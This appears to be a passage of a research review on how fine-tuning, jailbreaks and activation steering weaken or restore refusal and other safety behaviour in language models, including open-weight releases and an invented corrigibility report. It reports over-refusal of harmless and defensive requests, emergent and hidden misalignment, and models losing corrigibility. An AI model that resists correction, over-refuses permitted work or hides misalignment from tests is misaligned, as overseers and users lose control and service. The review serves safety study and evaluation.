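Soubki and colleagues' main experiment shows that a trait can change a lot without being rewarded directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and included a user's suggested answer in each prompt. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong suggestion in the final test, while wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with suggestions that were right 25 percent of the time or less. The equation matched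 the measured changes to within 0.033 on average.

Calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can account for a change only after it has happened and can't forecast training. It also doesn't show that a trait has reached a limit inside the model. The stall applies only to the prompts used in training. Harder prompts, on which the answers still vary, would restart learning.

### How little training weakens refusal

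In 2023, Qi and colleagues found early evidence that safety training is fragile. They compromised a GPT model by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20 (recounted in Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Safety at One Shot*). They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusal.

Later studies agree that training on harmless data raises attack success, but the size of the increase varies widely. In Guo and colleagues' study, training on 100 harmless examples raised attack success from zero to as much as 85.7 percent. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three ordinary tasks (database queries, school maths and summarising conversations), attack success rose from 1.5 percent to between 7.6 and 30.9 percent.

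The training method accounts for some of the spread. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, the 85.7 percent in Guo and colleagues' experiment fell to 24.5 percent, and the 72.4 percent for Qwen fell to 0.1 percent. This protection weakened with more data. After 5,000 harmless examples, the two models' LoRA figures were 58.8 and 21.2 percent. An estimate of how many examples it takes to remove safety training can therefore be far off if it leaves out the training method.

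Guo and colleagues describe an "asymmetric fragility", in which safety collapses while other abilities decline only slightly. This pattern is clearer in Qwen than in Llama. In the versions with 256 safety examples, scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 74.0 to 70.9 percent in Qwen but from 66.5 to 52.5 percent in Llama. General damage to the model's abilities may have contributed to Llama's loss of refusal, but it is unlikely to explain Qwen's.

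Models also differ in how easily training weakens their safety. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on four post-trained models. Training on just 13 harmful examples greatly weakened safety in two of the models, while Gemma 2 held up against all but one method.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in areas the training data didn't cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They named this effect emergent misalignment. Matched control data did not produce it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites later work that suggests why the change spreads. A model can learn only the narrow bad habit if the training adds a penalty for changing elsewhere. Without that penalty, training produces the broader change, which is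 more stable and efficient.

Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning in general. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports on models trained on harmless but unusual preferences, including aesthetic ones. After training on one dataset, 5.9 percent of coherent answers were classified as misaligned, and after another, 4.5 percent. Studies that report rates under 10 percent after malicious training therefore need to compare them with rates after harmless training.

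Vaugrante and colleagues saw much larger effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from about 0.07 in the original models to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia answers, then fell to 0.43 after further training on right ones. Harmful training moved the models 69 percent of the way to 1, and safe training moved them 39 percent of the way back to 0, so with equal data they were easier to make harmful than safe again, on average. But safe training took the full-size GPT-4.1 from 0.80 to 0.18, or 78 percent of the way to 0, so the weak average recovery is mostly due to two smaller models.

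The harmfulness measure makes recovery look worse than it would to a typical user. The models answered each prompt ten times, and only the most harmful answer counted. If a model gives a harmful answer 7 percent of the time, about half of its sets of ten answers will include at least one harmful answer. A worst-of-ten score is a reasonable way to look for remaining danger, and it has more headroom near the safe end than an average does, but it can't be compared directly with single-answer rates.

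Other studies found faster recovery. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 35 training steps on correct health advice reduced a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.5 percent. According to *Correct, Don't Delete*, that model had become misaligned through training on insecure code, so training in one subject reduced misalignment learned in another. However, a model realigned with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than one realigned with correct code, which suggests that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the wider misbehaviour without undoing what the model learned.

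Differences in answer length can make training toward safety look easier than training away from it. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With this difference in place, about 40 examples of good advice were enough to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again.

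Standard tests can also miss misalignment that remains after a model has been realigned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave misaligned answers to the usual questions only about 0.1 percent of the time. But when a system prompt about coding made the setting resemble its original training, it still misbehaved on two of the eight questions.

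### How quickly refusal comes back

The fastest reported safety recoveries involve refusing plainly harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful examples, then on a single refusal example. Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to repair models that had become less safe after training on 100 harmless examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Study | Model | Original | Weakened | Restored |
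|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, with 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 0.0 |

Taken at face value, these figures reverse the usual asymmetry, since one safe example outweighed 100 harmful ones. In three of the four rows, the model ended up safer than it began. But the comparison favored the safe example, which an algorithm chose from 256 candidates and the model trained on ten times. The choice of example also affected the results. On Llama 2, general refusals reduced attack success from 95.2 percent to almost zero, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4 percent.

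A more serious problem is that the models may have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind. Zhang and colleagues checked that the restored models could still do their tasks and answer academic questions, but those checks wouldn't show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the training signal. The parameter changes from one general refusal overlapped heavily with those from the whole set of 256 (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means complete overlap). That would fit the narrow gate that Arditi and colleagues found in the activations, but it would also fit a general habit of refusing.

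Guo and colleagues argue that the weakened models kept their knowledge of harm but lost the link from that knowledge to a refusal. They copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the weakened one, which restored 96.9 percent of its preference for refusing. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would transfer the behaviour wherever the damage was. Starting the answer with an apology also cut attack success, from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. This result is ambiguous too, because such an opening makes even base models refuse.

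Repair worked less well in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, where Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 recovered only part of their lost safety. The method that restored the most safety also reduced Llama 3.1's general ability the most, and further safety training sometimes made Gemma 2 less safe when earlier attacks had failed to weaken it. After several rounds of damage and repair, both damage and repair became harder. The harmful and safe datasets differed in source and size, so these results show what a defender might face but can't establish whether it is easier to make a model safer or less safe.

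### Room for improvement on harder tests

A model that refuses nearly every direct harmful request may still give way to jailbreaks, and safety training can have a large effect on its resistance to them. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on only 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". They trained the model to disagree with each statement while they perturbed its activations in the way that would most push it to agree. None of the statements mentioned harmful requests or refusal.

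Attack success then fell to almost zero on direct requests and on five kinds of jailbreak. In two of these, the attacker could inspect the trained model's internals and tailor the attack to them. Scores on academic knowledge, maths and truthfulness barely changed. Training Llama 3 8B with settings that Merzouk and colleagues had tuned only for Qwen also made it much harder to attack.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training leaves a model as safe as it can be. Assistants already tend to score well on the traits used in the experiment, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, yet making those traits harder to disturb improved behaviour on a different and more demanding test. The result also suggests that the training strengthened something broader than a list of forbidden topics, as the character account would predict, though the experiment did not measure the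 model's position on the Assistant Axis.

Some of the improvement came from greater caution. After training, Qwen wrongly refused 66 percent of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, up from 53 percent. A related method that trained on thousands of harmful prompts produced similar attack success but refused 99 percent of the harmless ones, so the two methods would have looked about equally good without this check.

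## What easily removed safety behaviour means for deployment

A safety score describes how a model behaves as its developer delivers it. Even when the score is high, someone may need little data, computation or access to reduce the model's safety behaviour to a stated level. How much this matters depends on who can change the model and what the changed model could do.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the weights). For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But people who run the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards however well it scores, so CAISI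 treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

### Who can change the model

A large drop under activation steering is weak evidence of what someone could do to a hosted model through prompts alone. Measuring how far prompts can move the trait is more useful, though it still leaves out the safeguards around the model. A provider can filter requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts and block a jailbreak after learning of it. Anthropic, for instance, invites security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. A provider can also restrict access to particular versions. Baptista and Chen report that Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations.

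The training experiments are directly relevant when customers can fine-tune a hosted model. Harmless data can weaken refusal too, so a provider can't rely on screening customers' data for harmful examples. It can test each model after training, add safety examples and keep its filters running. Movement in the safe direction also matters, because it indicates how easily the provider could repair any damage. Measuring how far a model moves in either direction doesn't show whether the provider takes these steps.

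People who hold a model's weights can prompt, steer or train it without anyone watching, and can leave out any filter that isn't part of the model. They can also share the modified model, so one person can remove the safety behaviour for everyone else. If removal costs $1,000 and 5,000 people use the modified copy, the cost is 20 cents each, and a defence that makes removal ten times as expensive raises it to only $2. With a hosted model, each person who wants to misuse it has to get past the safeguards, and the provider may then fix the weakness they used.

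For open weights, the main question is therefore what the model could help someone do if it never refused. Asymmetric steerability doesn't measure that, or how hard the safety behaviour is to remove, which depends on how easily the trait can be lowered, regardless of what happens when someone steers it up.

### Weakening safety by accident

People who steer a model for other reasons can weaken its safety without meaning to. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors for nine traits, none chosen to affect refusal, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. At a steering strength of 1.5, the vectors raised the success rate of jailbreaks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the shifts were usually under 15 points.

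The largest rise, 57 points, requires a baseline of at most 43 percent, and the largest fall, 50 points, requires a baseline of at least 50 percent. The two must therefore come from different conditions, so they don't show that steering is about equally strong in both directions.

A trait's name also doesn't reliably indicate its effect on safety. Steering toward sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AIs, which evaluators usually count as unsafe, made them less successful. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering Llama 3.1 8B toward corrigibility, a safe trait, raised attack success by 18 points. Perhaps a vector for accepting changes also makes the model more compliant in general.

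### Removing the harmful part of a vector

If only part of a steering vector weakens refusal, a developer could remove that part and keep the rest. The obvious candidate is the part along the model's refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, removing it typically reduced the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25 percent.

Li and Kasneci instead learn which direction to remove. Write $v$ for the steering vector and $\hat r$ for a direction of length 1. The corrected vector is

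$$v^{*} = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r$$

and they choose $\hat r$ by solving

$$\min_{\hat r} L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0$$

The safety loss is larger when steering makes typical refusal words less likely in response to harmful requests. The effect loss measures how far the answers move from those produced by the original vector, and the last term measures any increase in refusal words on harmless requests. The optimisation doesn't guarantee that the solution meets the limits exactly.

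The researchers tested vectors for corrigibility, power seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

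Removing the learned direction from the steering vectors made both Qwen models harder to attack than they were without steering. The corrected vectors had 88 to 113 percent of the original effect on the trait, depending on the model. The improvement also carried over to three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci hadn't used to learn the direction.

Without the constraints, the corrected corrigibility vector raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests by 50 points. Llama's corrigibility score also fell below the unsteered baseline because the model declined to answer most questions. A developer who looked only at attack success would have preferred the unconstrained version.

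The Llama results also show how a floor effect can make a model look as if it is at a peak of safety, where any disturbance makes it less safe. On one jailbreak, adding the original vectors at strength 1.5 raised attack success by 29.9 points, and subtracting them raised it by 23.6. These figures are averages over three traits, and Llama's unsteered attack success was below 5 percent on every jailbreak. A vector that made the model safer could therefore lower the rate by less than 5 points, while one that made it less safe could raise it by dozens. If some vectors weaken safety when added and others when subtracted, the average will rise both ways even if no single trait is at a peak.

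### Predicting the side effects

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* suggests that risky vectors can be identified without running the steered model. On one kind of jailbreak, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85 percent of the variation in its effect on attack success in five of the six models, but only 2 percent in the smallest.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models. In Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal ranged from 0.01 to 0.24 across three analyses.

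Both findings could be right. Ong and colleagues had a judge model rate refusal on ordinary and borderline requests, while the earlier paper counted successful jailbreaks. The refusal correlations also come from a single model, Gemma 3 4B, which the earlier paper didn't test.

Ong and colleagues also object to similarity measures in general, because the similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, while side effects can depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. This is a good reason not to use similarity to predict side effects for every pair, but it doesn't rule out using it for refusal alone, where the prediction only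 runs one way. The case against the refusal check therefore rests on the weak correlations.

Their alternative is to estimate how a vector changes as it passes through later layers, then check whether the result points toward or away from a behaviour. For the 10 percent of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. That could help developers decide what to test first, but it would miss too many harmful effects to replace testing.

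### When a near-perfect score hides the damage

The choice of safety test can also hide a side effect of steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, using vectors designed to preserve refusal of harmful ones. With a difference-of-means vector, the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain harmful requests, but from 0.55 to 0.27 on harmful requests that included a jailbreak.

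Goyal and Daumé conclude that the steering preserved safety on familiar requests but not under attack. However, in log-odds, safety fell by 0.89 on familiar requests and 1.20 under attack, so the damage may have been similar in both cases and harder to see on familiar requests because scores there were near the ceiling. Three of their four other methods show the same pattern. The 0.89 is sensitive to small changes in the baseline, and would drop to 0.59 if the baseline were 0.96 instead of 0.97. Even so, a fall of 4 points from near the ceiling is not good evidence that steering left refusal intact.

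Tests of general ability are no substitute for safety tests. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of steering on 17 datasets. Reasoning changed by less than 2 percent on average, while social behaviours such as sycophancy and moral and political judgements changed much more. A customer who only checked that a steered model could still do its job would probably miss these larger changes.

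### Deliberate removal

Many people remove safeguards on purpose. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's (2026) article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models in one such category in May, up from about 600 in 2024. These upload counts don't show how many people use the models or for what.

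Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In October it took down one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but others remained. The rule is hard to apply because, as Stokel-Walker notes, a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for attacks.

According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, an international team tested 21 popular open-weight models and bypassed the safety protections of every one by modifying the model.

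Official assessments have mostly measured what unmodified open-weight models can do and whether they refuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI before the planned release of its weights. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests, so its failures there reflected limited ability. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 known software flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. It still completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

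A model's refusal score can depend heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks in which CAISI had it develop exploits step by step as an agent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

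### Which version should evaluators test?

If people will soon be using modified copies of a model, there is a strong case for testing a modified copy before release. OpenAI, for example, trained versions of its gpt-oss open-weight models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before publishing the models in August 2025. It found that these versions still fell short of its closed model o3.

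Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested a competitor's model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, in September 2026 and found that, without its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate test, the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. An evaluator needs both kinds of test because compliance doesn't measure how good the model's help would be.

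CAISI already separates capability from safeguards to some extent. It measured the abilities of closed US models without their usual outside filters, but it tested every model with its refusal training intact. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's exploit score, because the model never refused those tasks. It matters more for subjects where the model does refuse, since refusals can hide what it is capable of.

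The result of testing a modified copy depends on the evaluator's skill and budget, and someone may later find a better way to modify the model. A clumsy modification can also damage the model's abilities and make it look less dangerous than it is. The original version still matters because many people will use it unchanged, and its refusals affect what they get. For an open-weight release, it makes sense to use the original to estimate how safe the model will be for ordinary users and a modified copy to estimate what a determined person could do.

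*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate it. The delay may give defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove once the weights are out.

### Making removal more expensive

Developers have two main ways to make safety behaviour harder to remove. They can train a model so that its safeguards better withstand later fine-tuning, or they can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model learns less that would be harmful to reveal.

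Neither is yet a strong barrier. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) says that curating the training data makes models about ten times as resistant to tampering, but that current techniques withstand only "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step updates the model on one batch of examples, so 200 steps with 16 examples per batch would take 3,200 examples. That is more than the 10 or 100 examples that were enough in some earlier experiments, but still a small dataset. The Waterloo team likewise concluded that current defences can't guarantee that a model will stay safe once others can modify it.

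Any measurement of the effort needed to remove safety behaviour is also an upper bound, because it is based on the easiest attack the tester tried. A defence can appear to raise that effort tenfold only because nobody has yet tried the attack it is weak against. The Waterloo team built TamperBench, a shared set of tests, partly so that researchers could try many kinds of attack on the same model.

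Filtering training data suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, but it can't stop users from supplying the missing information in a prompt or through further training. It is also poorly suited to traits such as corrigibility, because a model can resist correction without any rare facts that a developer could leave out. If resistance to tampering makes a model harder to change in both directions, a developer who later finds a safety problem will have more trouble fixing it.

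### The case for open weights in defence

Defenders also need models that will discuss attacks. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an AI agent and asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Andrew Ng argued in his newsletter, The Batch, that the case shows how open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety.

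The episode is good evidence that more refusal can do harm, but weaker evidence for unrestricted public release, because a provider could also help defenders by giving vetted organisations a less restricted version. That arrangement depends on the provider approving the right people quickly enough during an attack, and it leaves out defenders the provider doesn't know or won't serve.

Experts disagree about whether the benefits of releasing such models justify the risks. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Transformer article, reports that the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward sees clear risks in giving them away but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the benefits don't justify the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.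 Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal helped make this kind of modification possible, wants people to be able to customise models without removing nearly all the restrictions.

The danger a modified model adds depends on what attackers could already use. If equally capable models without safeguards are available, one more makes little difference. If the new model is clearly more capable than any of the models available without safeguards, the difficulty of removing its safeguards matters more, because even a short delay gives defenders time to fix flaws.

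### A report on one trait

A useful safety report would give the baseline, the steering results and the difficulty of removing the behaviour separately. The example below uses invented numbers for corrigibility in an imaginary model. The questions are about whether the model would accept a new goal that is about as helpful, honest and harmless as its current one.

| Measurement | Invented result |
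|---|---|
| Baseline on multiple-choice questions | 384 corrigible answers out of 400 (96.0%; 95 percent interval 93.6% to 97.5%), with each question asked in both option orders |
| Steering at equal strength | Down 1.6 and up 0.7 in log-odds, on 120 other questions with baselines near 50% |
| Random control vectors | Down 0.1 in log-odds, whether added or subtracted |
| Written answers | Accepts correction in 88 of 100 tasks (interval 80% to 93%); 52 after steering down and 90 after steering up |
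| Side effect on refusal | Jailbreak success rises from 9% to 21% after steering toward corrigibility |
| Removal cost, to below 50 of the 100 written tasks | By prompt: no success in 200 attempts. By fine-tuning: 60 examples and $4 |
| Restoration cost, back to at least 88 tasks | 300 examples and $15; acceptance of harmful new goals rises from 3% to 11% |

On the 400 questions alone, a ceiling could have explained why corrigibility hardly rose. The 120 questions with baselines near 50 percent rule out that explanation for this model. On those questions, steering lowers the chance of a corrigible answer to about 17 percent or raises it to about 67 percent, and the control vectors are too weak to account for the difference. Steering also lowers corrigibility in written answers.

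The restoration row needs the extra figure for harmful goals because training a model to accept correction can make it accept too much. A developer should also repeat the removal test on the restored model, since its training history may have made the behaviour easier to remove a second time.

What these results mean for deployment depends on how the model is released. If a company offers the model only through prompts, the 200 failed attempts are some reassurance, but a more skilled attacker might succeed, so it would still need monitoring. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it should retest every customer's version, because many ordinary training sets contain far more than 60 examples. Before publishing the weights, it should assume that some copies will resist correction and base the decision mainly on what the model can do, which this table doesn't measure. Being able to restore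 the behaviour for $15 helps a provider or customer who wants it back, but doesn't protect against people who removed it on purpose.
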